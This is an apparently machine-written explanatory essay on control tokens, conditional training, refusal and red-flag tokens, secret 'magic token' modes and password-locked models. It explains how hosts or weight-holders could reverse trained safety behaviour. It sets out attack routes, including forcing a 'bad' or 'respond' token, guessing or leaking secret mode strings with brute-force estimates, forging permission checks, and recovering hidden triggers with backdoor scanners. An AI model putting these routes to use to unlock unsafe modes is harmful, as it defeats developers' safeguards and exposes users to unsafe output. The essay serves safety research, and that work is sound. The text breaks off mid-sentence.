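# Control tokens and conditioning prefixes as a way to reverse a language model's trained dispositions

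## What does it mean for a disposition to depend on a token, and who could change it?

Control tokens and conditioning prefixes are short pieces of input that select how a language model behaves. A developer can train one model on both good and bad examples of some behaviour, label each example accordingly, and afterwards put the "good" label in front of every input. The model learns both behaviours, and the label selects between them. A behaviour can also come to depend on a prompt by accident, when a developer trains it under that particular prompt. The worry is that someone could use the "bad" label to bring back the bad behaviour. How serious this is depends on who can write the label and what else can change the model's behaviour.

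### Tokens, templates and finetuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each with a number, its id. For each id, the model has a vector (a list of numbers learned in training), and it computes with these vectors rather than the letters. It outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

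Even an ordinary chat assistant depends on a few tokens to behave like an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how such an assistant is made. Pretraining on a huge corpus produces a base model, which continues any text. Finetuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, then teaches the model the form of a conversation. The chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", which a piece of code called the chat template produces by joining the messages with markers that show who is speaking. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Two chat models with the same Mistral-7B base use different markers, and each performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

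Many markers are reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for structure, each with its own id and learned vector. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists the ones for its Gemma models, whose instruction-tuning examples all include them. A reserved token is distinct from the characters that spell it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the Qwen3 models, the twelve characters of the marker that opens a turn can reach the model as one reserved id or as six ordinary subwords. Both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in a log. The tokenizer, which runs on the server, determines which version the model receives.

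A system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions, usually from an application's developer, that the template places at the start of the conversation. Its wording has no special status. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses of language models to instructions and data arriving through the same channel. Developers have trained models to give some parts of the input priority over others, but the input is still a single sequence.

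Finetuning used to mean updating every parameter of a model, which takes a lot of memory and compute. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less, so its requirements are the relevant ones for anyone who wants to change how a released model behaves. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has n inputs and m outputs and the adapter has rank r, the correction takes r(n + m) parameters instead of nm. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as example sizes. At those sizes, a square matrix has about 16.8 million parameters and its adapter has 65,536, or one for every 256. The saving is greater with wider matrices, with lower ranks, or if some matrices get no adapter. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it trains 10,000 times fewer parameters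 for GPT-3 than full finetuning and uses a third of the memory.

### The gate as a hidden variable

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or writing insecure code. A disposition is gated if training has attached it to a particular tag, prompt or token, called the gate, so that this same short input changes the tendency across a wide range of requests. Dependence on input is not enough to make a disposition gated, because every model responds to its input.

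Gates also exist without labels. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, who propose a separate input channel for such controls, ask the reader to imagine a training corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that only predicts the next token has to infer the source of a passage from what it has read so far. Write c for the source, or more generally for the value of the gate, and the prediction is an average over the possible values:

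$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}, c)\; p(c \mid \text{context})$$

The factor p(token | context, c) is the model's prediction for a given c. The factor p(c | context) is how probable the context makes each c, and Castillo and colleagues write that it "belongs to whoever writes the context". A few sentences in the style of Reddit make Reddit a more probable value of c, and the model then continues in that style.

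Suppose, for illustration, that the model produces unwanted text with probability 0.1% when c is "good" and 20% when c is "bad". If an ordinary context implies a 1% chance of "bad", the overall probability of unwanted text is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. If someone writes a context that implies a 60% chance of "bad", the probability becomes 0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 0.1%, or about 12%. This is about a fortyfold rise, even though the model still writes the same way under each value of c.

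Moving the implied chance of "bad" from 1% to 60% may not take much text. Under Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds of "bad" by the ratio of its probability under "bad" to its probability under "good". The odds have to go from 1:99 to 3:2, a factor of about 150. If every sentence is three times as likely under "bad" as under "good", five sentences are enough.

Suppose instead that the model receives c as an input, in both training and use. It then predicts p(token | context, c) directly, without having to infer c from the context. When c is set to "good", the probability of unwanted text in the example stays at 0.1%, whatever the context suggests about c. This is the basic argument for explicit labels, and for conditional training, which labels both good and bad text.

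The case is idealised, though. The probability p(token | context, c) still depends on the context, so 0.1% is an average over the contexts that came with a "good" label in training. A "good" label followed by three pages of bad text may never have occurred in training, and the formula does not determine what a model does with it. A trained network also need not follow the formula. If label and content agreed throughout training, a model that relies mostly on content will fit the data nearly as well, at least once enough text is visible to infer the label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the markers for who is speaking. A transformer with two layers could implement a simple and reliable rule, which is to find the most recent reserved token and then read the role that follows it. Training does not guarantee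 that a model learns this rule, since less reliable ones score almost as well on ordinary conversations.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a similar, older theoretical result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. They assume that the two remain distinguishable, meaning that for each further sentence drawn from the ill-behaved component, the KL divergence (the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two components give it) exceeds some amount β. Each such sentence then raises the log odds of the ill-behaved component by at least β on average, so a long enough prompt overcomes any α above zero. With the invented numbers above, if training cut the initial chance of "bad" a hundredfold, an attacker would need only four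 or five more sentences. Under a further assumption, Wolf and colleagues prove that a protective prompt placed at the front lengthens the attack by a finite amount but does not guarantee good behaviour.

The practical importance of this result depends on the assumption that the better-behaved and worse-behaved parts of the model's distribution stay distinguishable however long the text runs. The split itself is not a substantive assumption, because any distribution can be divided this way. Wolf and colleagues estimated β on models of the LLaMA family and built prompts that did misalign them, which is decent support for the assumption in models of that generation. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and an input filter, for example, might block it. Even so, the result may explain why some developers would rather remove bad text from the training data (data filtering) than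 label it.

### Three positions for an attacker

An attacker may be able to supply text, to run the model, or to change its weights.

Someone who can only supply text might type it into a chat window or plant it in a web page or email that the model will read later. Planting instructions in material that the model is meant to treat as data is called prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues study a narrow case in which the attacker controls only the text of a single tool result, and not the system prompt, the user's task or the server's settings. In the formula, a text supplier can influence the implied chance p(c | context), but they cannot set c itself if c is a reserved token and the server encodes typed-in markers as ordinary subwords. If the gate is an English phrase, they can write it themselves, although it will appear in the user's turn or a tool result rather than in the system prompt.

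The host, meaning anyone who runs the model, writes the system prompt, chooses the template and the tokenizer, and can put the "bad" label directly in front of every request. The host also controls sampling, and can make particular tokens more or less likely or write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue from there. Hugging Face documents that last technique as a routine way to get well-formed output. A company that rents a closed model from its developer usually writes a system prompt and may be able to adjust the sampling, but the developer controls the tokenizer and any hidden label. NIST has no separate category for the host and treats control over sampling as a richer form of query access.

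Anyone who can change the weights can change p(token | context, c). They can finetune the model to act under "good" as it used to act under "bad", so the gate no longer prevents that behavior. NIST calls this ability model control and notes that people can gain it through openly available weights or through the finetuning services that some developers sell for closed models. Finetuning is the best-studied method, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) also lists pruning, merging models and several other modifications that can weaken safeguards.

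With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, one person can hold all three positions. That person can also delete any filter the developer shipped with the model, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. The developer cannot monitor how the model is used or recall it. When an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Enough finetuning can undo any model's safeguards, so Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful finetuning sufficiently onerous. A useful measure of a safeguard is therefore its tamper resistance, the amount of modification it takes to undo it. A gate seems to have little tamper resistance, because a host can flip it without modifying the model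 at all.

### Disposition and knowledge

A model can be safe to ask how to make a poison either because it refuses to give information it has, like a chemist who won't explain, or because it lacks the information, like a child who would happily explain but doesn't know how. Much confusion about filtering comes from treating these two cases as the same.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the difference between capabilities and propensities, their word for dispositions. More capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises with it along an S-shaped logistic curve. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak. For example, an agent choosing between gambles does badly if it is reckless or too timid to take a good bet. They therefore model a propensity's effect by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling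 one, which gives a hill with a band of suitable values in the middle. They shifted the propensities of six model families in both directions, measured the shifts, and found that propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

A gate acts on a model's dispositions. The model has the same parameters whether it refuses under "good" or complies under "bad", so whatever it learned about chemistry is available in both cases. Filtering is meant to keep the knowledge out of the model, and most of the encouraging evidence for it concerns knowledge rather than dispositions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore by finetuning. Other groups had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, with much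 less durable results. Variants of one such model, tested by O'Brien and colleagues, did not consistently resist finetuning better than unfiltered models.

Their explanation, which they present as speculation, is that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas toxicity or a readiness to comply requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. A later review by Casper and colleagues describes the same pattern, but it adds little independent support because the two papers share lead authors and much of their evidence. The distinction seems likely. If it holds, success at filtering out virology is weak evidence that filtering could remove a tendency to write insecure code, particularly because a model that can recognise a security hole has most of what it needs to write one.

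### Attack success rate

Experiments on all these questions tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts after which the model does what the attacker wanted. Benchmarks differ in what they count as success. For example, two benchmarks test prompt injection, but InjecAgent checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool, while AgentDojo runs the whole task and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

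The number of tries matters at least as much. In the invented example, a context that implied a 60% chance of "bad" gave unwanted text 12% of the time. With the same model and prompt, an attacker who samples ten independent replies and keeps the worst will get unwanted text about 72% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons often mix up quantities of this sort, and that differences in the judge, the set of harmful requests or the system's settings can make a comparison just as unreliable. A difference between two conditions in one experiment is usually more trustworthy than a difference between two papers' results.

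## How does training tie behaviour to a control token?

The simplest way to tie behaviour to a label is to put the label in front of the relevant training text and otherwise train as usual. A label that reliably accompanies one kind of text makes that text easier to predict, so the model learns to rely on the label.

### Labels for the source of a text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters this way. They cut 140 gigabytes of text into short sequences and started each one with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. Theirs learned the probability of the text given the code c, one token at a time:

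$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c)$$

The architecture stays the same, because the code is the first token and every later position can use it. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under one code and a four-star product review under another. Much of the web text had its address as the code, so users could make up addresses to specify a topic or date. Keskar and colleagues wanted to give users more control over style and content, and did not present the codes as a safety measure.

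In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training, mainly to make training more efficient. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether such labels help pretraining in general.

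The labels still worked after that last stage of training on 16 billion unlabelled tokens. Putting Wikipedia's address at the front of the input made the model's output several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model given no address. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but a fair amount of further training on unlabelled text does not seem to erase a gate.

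Replacing the addresses with random strings gave the same average benchmark score. A label apparently doesn't need to mean anything to be useful in training, as long as it groups similar documents together. A developer could therefore use a meaningless string and keep it secret.

### Conditional training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text by quality instead of source. They wanted a model to learn from bad text without imitating it, and tested this on toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's official style guide.

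For toxicity, they split the training documents into sentences and scored each one with an existing classifier. They put a "good" token before sentences that scored below a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. An estimated toxicity probability of about 0.06% was enough for a "bad" label. For personal information, a single detected item was enough. "Bad" therefore meant something closer to "not clearly clean" than to "harmful". They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

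The model then trained on everything, including the labels. For a document with sentences x¹ to xⁿ and labels c¹ to cⁿ, training maximises the log probability of the whole sequence, which splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \pi(c^i \mid \text{earlier text}) + \log \pi(x^i \mid \text{earlier text},\, c^i) \Big]$$

The first term of the training objective trains the model to predict the next label, and so to estimate whether the text is about to turn bad. The second trains it to write a good sentence after "good" and a bad one after "bad". Gao and colleagues left the labels out of their training objective, so their model was not trained to predict them.

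Because the model can predict labels, it can also write them. After a hostile passage, it might well write "bad" and then produce more text of that kind. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues started every generation with "good" and had the sampler, the software that draws the tokens, set the probability of "bad" to zero at every step. For toxicity and personal information, they also blocked further "good" tokens, so the one at the start applied to the whole text. For Python, they let the model write "good" before each line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

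Their models had 124 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

### How well conditional training worked

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from each model without a prompt and averaged the classifier's scores. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, after conditional training. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so the scores would not reflect any kind of toxicity it fails to detect.

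Conditional training had little effect on ordinary language ability. After finetuning on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinarily trained model, and the personal-information model did slightly better than the ordinary one. Conditional training did worse than ordinary training on a test of writing working code.

One alternative they tested was filtering, which discarded every document with too poor an average score and repeated the remaining ones until the model had seen the same number of tokens. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing bad text on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But on the Python and personal information tasks, it moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. They used similarity to GPT-3's output as a rough proxy for general ability.

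The filtered model in this comparison would still have seen some bad text, because the filter judged whole documents by their average and would usually have kept a vicious sentence in an otherwise polite document. Conditional training had the advantage of labelling individual sentences, which Korbak and colleagues found to be much better than labelling whole documents. A filter that removed single sentences might also have done better, although it would have left gaps in the text.

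They also attacked the models automatically. In each of ten rounds, another language model received some of the most successful prompts so far and wrote 20 new ones, and the target model answered each prompt 512 times. On toxicity and personal information, the average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary training. Filtering was also robust, but the most robust method on toxicity, by a wide margin, was unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.

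Scores were still rising after the tenth round for every method, so these attacks had not reached their limit. Averages can also hide the worst cases, which matter because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The strongest toxicity prompt that Korbak and colleagues list scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the conditional one. For personal information, the strongest prompt scored higher against the conditional model (0.058) than against the ordinary one (0.036). Each of these scores comes from a single example.

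In all these attacks, the "good" token came before the attacker's prompt and the sampler blocked "bad", so the attacker could supply text but could not change the control token. The results are fairly good evidence that a control token can keep working despite hostile text in a small model, but the attacks did not test what happens when the attacker can choose the token.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to be there from the start. They took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and added the labels for the rest. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were added halfway and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. The model with labels throughout was as bad after ten rounds of attack as a finetuned model was after one.

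Part of this gap may come from introducing new tokens late. Performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of training after the labels appeared, and the shortest run had only about 300 million. The model with labels for the second half of training had much more time to recover and still did worse, so the advantage of starting early is probably real. Labels added in finetuning still reduced the amount of bad text.

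These results are early and small-scale, and the behaviours are simple enough that a classifier can recognise them with little compute. A tendency to deceive would be much harder to label sentence by sentence. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 technical report found good results for toxicity in a much larger model, with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. Other researchers have since put harmfulness tags into pretraining data. Castillo and colleagues also test their separate control channel against steering vectors, which someone with access to the model's internals adds to its activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

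### Refusal tokens

In conditional training, the developer supplies the token before the model writes anything. The model can also choose the token itself, after reading the request. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations in which refusals began with a new "refuse" token and all other answers with a new "respond" token.

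When a request comes in, the model assigns a probability to the "refuse" token. The developer can set a threshold T, and if the probability is above T, the software writes "refuse" and the model continues from there. Jain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it if the threshold is low, but makes up a date if the threshold is high.

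The other option is to add a bias b to the token's logit, the raw score the model turns into a probability. This multiplies the token's odds by e to the power b. A bias of 4 multiplies them by about 55, so a "refuse" token with a probability of 2% rises to about 53%. A bias of −4 divides the odds by the same factor. Changing b can therefore make a model much more or much less cautious without any training.

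The tests covered 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Many of the first group were incomplete or impossible to answer rather than dangerous. Even before anyone adjusted a threshold, adding the tokens to the training data reduced wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3% of the requests that the model should answer, and increased correct refusals. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 produced more correct refusals but raised wrongful ones to 22.8%.

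A version with a separate refusal token for each of five categories allowed finer control. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for only the two weakest categories, correct refusals in them rose by 5 and 8 percentage points, and wrongful refusals hardly changed. Blocking one token at a time reduced refusals in that token's category and mostly did not affect the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, because many of these also fit another category and the model refused them under a different token.

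The token does not fully determine the answer. After "refuse", the model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times. After "respond", it answered 277 times and refused 46 times, or 14% of the time. The model picked the token itself in these cases, so the counts don't measure how often it would comply if someone forced "respond" onto a request it was inclined to refuse. Jain and colleagues recognise the danger of a user inserting that token, and write that people who use the model through the provider's programming interface (API) should not have access to the token.

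### Red-flag tokens

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, use a token to report harmful output rather than to select a behaviour. They trained the model to produce a previously unused reserved token whenever its answer was harmful or about to become so. The provider withholds the answer if the token's probability passes a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model.

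The training objective has three parts:

- On harmful answers, the model learns to give the flag a high probability at every position up to a randomly chosen one, where the flag appears.
- After the flag, a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.
- On harmless conversations, a similar penalty keeps its predictions unchanged throughout.

None of this changes how likely the model is to write harmful text, because the second part deliberately preserves whatever the model would have written. The existing refusal training stays in place, and the flag is for cases where that training fails.

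Xhonneux and colleagues tested three models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, and counted the defence as successful if the model refused or raised the flag. The defence worked almost every time against attackers who wrote the first words of the model's answer or sampled up to 16 answers to the same request. Both attacks can get past a refusal at the start of an answer, but the model can raise the flag at any point.

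Attacks on the model's internals were more successful. One of them, which removes the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing, suppressed the flag in two of the three models, but not in the Llama model. Xhonneux and colleagues do not consider flagging applicable when the attacker has the weights, since the attacker can use a harmful answer whether or not it is flagged.

Finetuning through a provider's service is different because the provider keeps the weights. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag training in a LoRA adapter. After an attacker had finetuned the Llama model on about 100 harmful examples, they added the adapter back, and the model again flagged much of its harmful output, with some false alarms. A version trained to put the flag only at the start of an answer recovered much less well. Refusal tokens may share this weakness because they also come at the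 start, but the experiment did not test them.

### What remains in the weights

Conditional training leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model and may even make it easier to elicit. An ordinary model imitates a mix of good and bad text, whereas a conditional model given the "bad" token imitates only the bad text.

The published toxicity scores are for text generated after "good", but a rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that a quarter of the training text had a "bad" label, and that the conditional model's two modes, mixed in that proportion, would be as toxic as the ordinary model. The average toxicity after "bad" would then be

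$$\frac{0.0141 - 0.75 \times 0.0011}{0.25} \approx 0.053$$

This is nearly four times the ordinary model's score and almost 50 times the score after "good". The true share of "bad" text could be quite different, and a smaller share would give a higher number.

The other two methods are less direct. Refusal tokens don't require any harmful answers in the training data, but they let anyone who controls the sampler switch the model between answering and refusing. Red-flag training does use harmful answers, and leaves the model as able to write them as before. Inoculation prompting also trains on bad examples. A developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during finetuning and omits the request later, but the trigger is usually an ordinary sentence that any user could type.

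In each of the three token methods, much of the protection is outside the model. Someone has to supply "good", block "bad", keep users from inserting "respond", or withhold an answer that carries a flag. The provider of a closed model can do all of this reliably, but a person who downloads the weights can choose not to.

In an early online forum discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, one commenter warned that a bug or a leak of the weights could release a model with its "bad" mode intact. Another, who was enthusiastic about the method, agreed that it would be unwise to publish the weights of a model with, say, a tag for criminality. This commenter suggested training a second model to imitate the first with the tag permanently off, and publishing only the second, though they expected it to be bad at writing crime fiction.

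## What can someone do who sets the prompt or runs the model?

Anyone who writes the system prompt can select a model's bad behaviour if they know the label for it. A developer who wants to keep a permissive mode for internal use can make the label a secret random string, so customers don't know what to write. The clearest example is the "magic tokens" in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

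### Magic tokens

Si and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to have three modes. For each of about 11,000 safety-related English prompts, the original model wrote a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered answer and a refusal. Each type of answer went into the training data with its own random eight-character string in the system prompt. These strings are called magic tokens, but they are ordinary text, which a tokenizer would normally split into several subwords. The training was ordinary finetuning, with about 40,000 general conversations mixed in.

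The developer's server adds one of the strings to the system prompt, where users can't see it. The safe string is for the public, and the refusing string is for requests that a moderation system has flagged. The unfiltered string is for red-teaming, in which developers attack their own models to find weaknesses.

The strings changed the model's behaviour a great deal. These are the averages over five English test sets, as judged by the developers' own classifier:

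| String in the system prompt | Safe, constructive answers | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The 67.8% figure understates how often the unfiltered string produces unsafe answers to harmful requests, because one of the test sets, XSTest, consists mostly of harmless questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 87% of the answers were unsafe. On XSTest, half of the 450 answers were unsafe, including 71% of the answers to the 200 harmful questions. This implies that about a third of the harmless questions also got unsafe answers, although Si and colleagues emphasise that the unfiltered mode is restrained when a question is harmless.

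### When the string is wrong or missing

Si and colleagues also trained a version on English and Chinese safety policies together, and tested it with the safe string, a random string and no system prompt. They scored each answer 0 if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and constructive, then rescaled the average to a maximum of 100. On the English tests, the model scored 97.45 with the safe string, 93.97 with no system prompt and 90.83 with a random string. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.29.

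These scores give only an upper limit on the share of unsafe answers, because refusals also lose points. With a random string, the share was at most 9.2%. For the original Qwen3-8B it was at most 21.7%, so the unfiltered string made unsafe answers at least three times as common as they were before the finetuning. The rough estimate for Korbak and colleagues' toxicity model also suggested that a model in its "bad" mode is worse than a model that never had modes.

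According to Si and colleagues, invalid strings lead to a safe mode "inherited from Qwen3-8B's priors". That can't be the whole explanation, because the finetuned model scored 12 to 16 points higher than Qwen3-8B even without a valid string. The finetuning must have made the default behaviour safer. This was not inevitable, since the model would have scored only about 62 if it had picked one of its three modes at random when given an unknown string.

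The safe fallback is useful, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The model also did somewhat worse with a random string than with no system prompt. The difference was larger on English jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, where the model scored 83.35 with a random string and 87.40 without a system prompt. Si and colleagues don't say how many random strings they tried, and a few could have partly triggered the unfiltered mode without this being visible in the average.

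### How long the string stays secret

There are 36⁸ possible strings of eight lowercase letters and digits, or about 2.8 trillion (41 bits). Someone who sent 1,000 guesses a second to a provider's server would need about 45 years on average, and the provider would probably notice. Someone with the weights could guess in private and use more hardware. Assuming one graphics processor could test 1,000 strings a second, a thousand processors would take about 16 days on average. A longer string would easily prevent this.

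Leaks are harder to prevent. A user who gets the model to repeat its system prompt would normally learn only the safe string, because that is the one used in public. The unfiltered string could leak from the training data, the logs or the red-teaming staff. Anyone who knew it could type it into a chat, whereas a provider can keep users from entering a reserved token. Si and colleagues did not report testing the unfiltered string in a user's message, so it is unclear how well it would work there. To replace a leaked string, the developer would have to finetune the model again.

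Si and colleagues withheld the version of their model with the unfiltered mode instead of relying on secrecy. They published a variant without that mode but with an additional one, called "adhere", for general assistance. On six safety benchmarks, the variant's answers were safe 96.7% of the time in its safe mode and 62.4% of the time in "adhere" mode, compared with 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B. Someone who runs the published variant can still choose a mode that is less safe than the original model. This probably adds little danger, since the original is public too.

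### Keys that unlock knowledge

Secret strings can also control access to an ability or a subject. Password-locked models hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024, *SUDOLM*) trained Llama models to discuss a restricted subject only when the system prompt contained a key of ten random tokens. They had in mind uses such as a medical model that gives licensed doctors information it withholds from the public.

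They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For a restricted question x with the key k, the training minimises

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{+} \mid k, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{+} \mid k, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{-} \mid k, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{-} \mid k, x)}\right)$$

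Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training, and β sets how strongly the training discourages departures from that copy. When the prompt contains the key, the preferred answer y₊ is a detailed reply and y₋ is a refusal. Without the key, y₊ is the refusal and y₋ is the detailed reply. As with other gates, the knowledge is in the weights whether or not the key is present.

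For medical questions, three models correctly answered or refused at least 99.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues also taught the models facts about invented authors and then restricted those facts. On questions about them, the models were right 95% to 98% of the time, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 91%.

To simulate guessing, Liu and colleagues gave each model ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). They concluded that only an exact match works, because the models always refused. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token key has about 150 bits, which is too many to guess. But a random wrong key will almost never share even one token with the real key, so the test doesn't show whether a key with nine of its ten tokens correct would work.

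Sharing is a bigger problem for these keys than for magic tokens, which Si and colleagues keep on the server. Every authorised user of SudoLM has the same fixed key and can pass it on. Liu and colleagues warn that a leaked key could let others control the model without authorisation.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SudoLM that uses readable permission labels instead of a secret key. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Three models answered 4% to 18% of the questions when the label was "public" and 79% to 100% when it gave permission for the wrong subject, though they should have refused in both cases. They had apparently learned to answer whenever the user had any permission, even if it was for a different subject.

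This is weak evidence against the original SudoLM, which was designed for a single key. The retrained Llama model also answered only 24% of the questions correctly when it had the correct permission, which is about chance on a four-option test, so the training may have gone badly.

Li and colleagues' method makes the model write out a permission check before it answers. With the wrong permission, their models almost never answered. However, anyone who runs the model can put the right permission in the system prompt, and may also be able to write the check in place of the model. When Li and colleagues inserted a false "mismatch" into the check for authorised questions, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. They do not report testing a false approval on unauthorised questions, but it might work just as well.

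### Recovering a hidden trigger

Someone who has the model's weights may not need to guess or steal the secret key. Liu and colleagues designed their key as a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Methods that help an auditor find a malicious trigger could therefore help someone else find a developer's secret key.

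*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Models memorise some of their training data, so when the scanner has the model generate text from almost no prompt, the text often includes backdoor training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then looks for phrases that recur in this text and tests which of them change the model's attention patterns and output the way triggers tend to.

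The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

An inexact trigger often works too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could elicit harmful responses.

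If magic tokens were this imprecise, someone guessing one would have far fewer than 2.8 trillion strings to try. If the first four characters were enough, for example, there would be only 1.7 million possibilities. But magic tokens may well be more precise than ordinary triggers, because the training requires the model to tell three random strings apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and a developer could do the same.

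There are other reasons to doubt that the scanner would work as well on magic tokens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, but the unfiltered mode produces all kinds of answers. The scanner may also miss fingerprinting triggers, which seem quite similar to magic tokens: they are secret phrases that let a developer identify its own model. Si and colleagues also trained their model to predict the answers but not the strings in front of them, which might make it less likely to write those strings. However, someone who has read their paper knows roughly what to look for, and the scanner does not assume that knowledge.

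Memorisation varies from one model to another. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they had built. They instead finetune a public model until its internal activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. These prompts tend to be close in meaning to the trigger. When the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, for example, milder prompts about Harry Potter also stood out. The method is much less promising when the trigger is a random string, because there are no related topics to search.

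Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method takes the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, in matrices that process the input to the early layers. For each token t in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly this difference acts on the token's vector x at that layer, and standardises the result:

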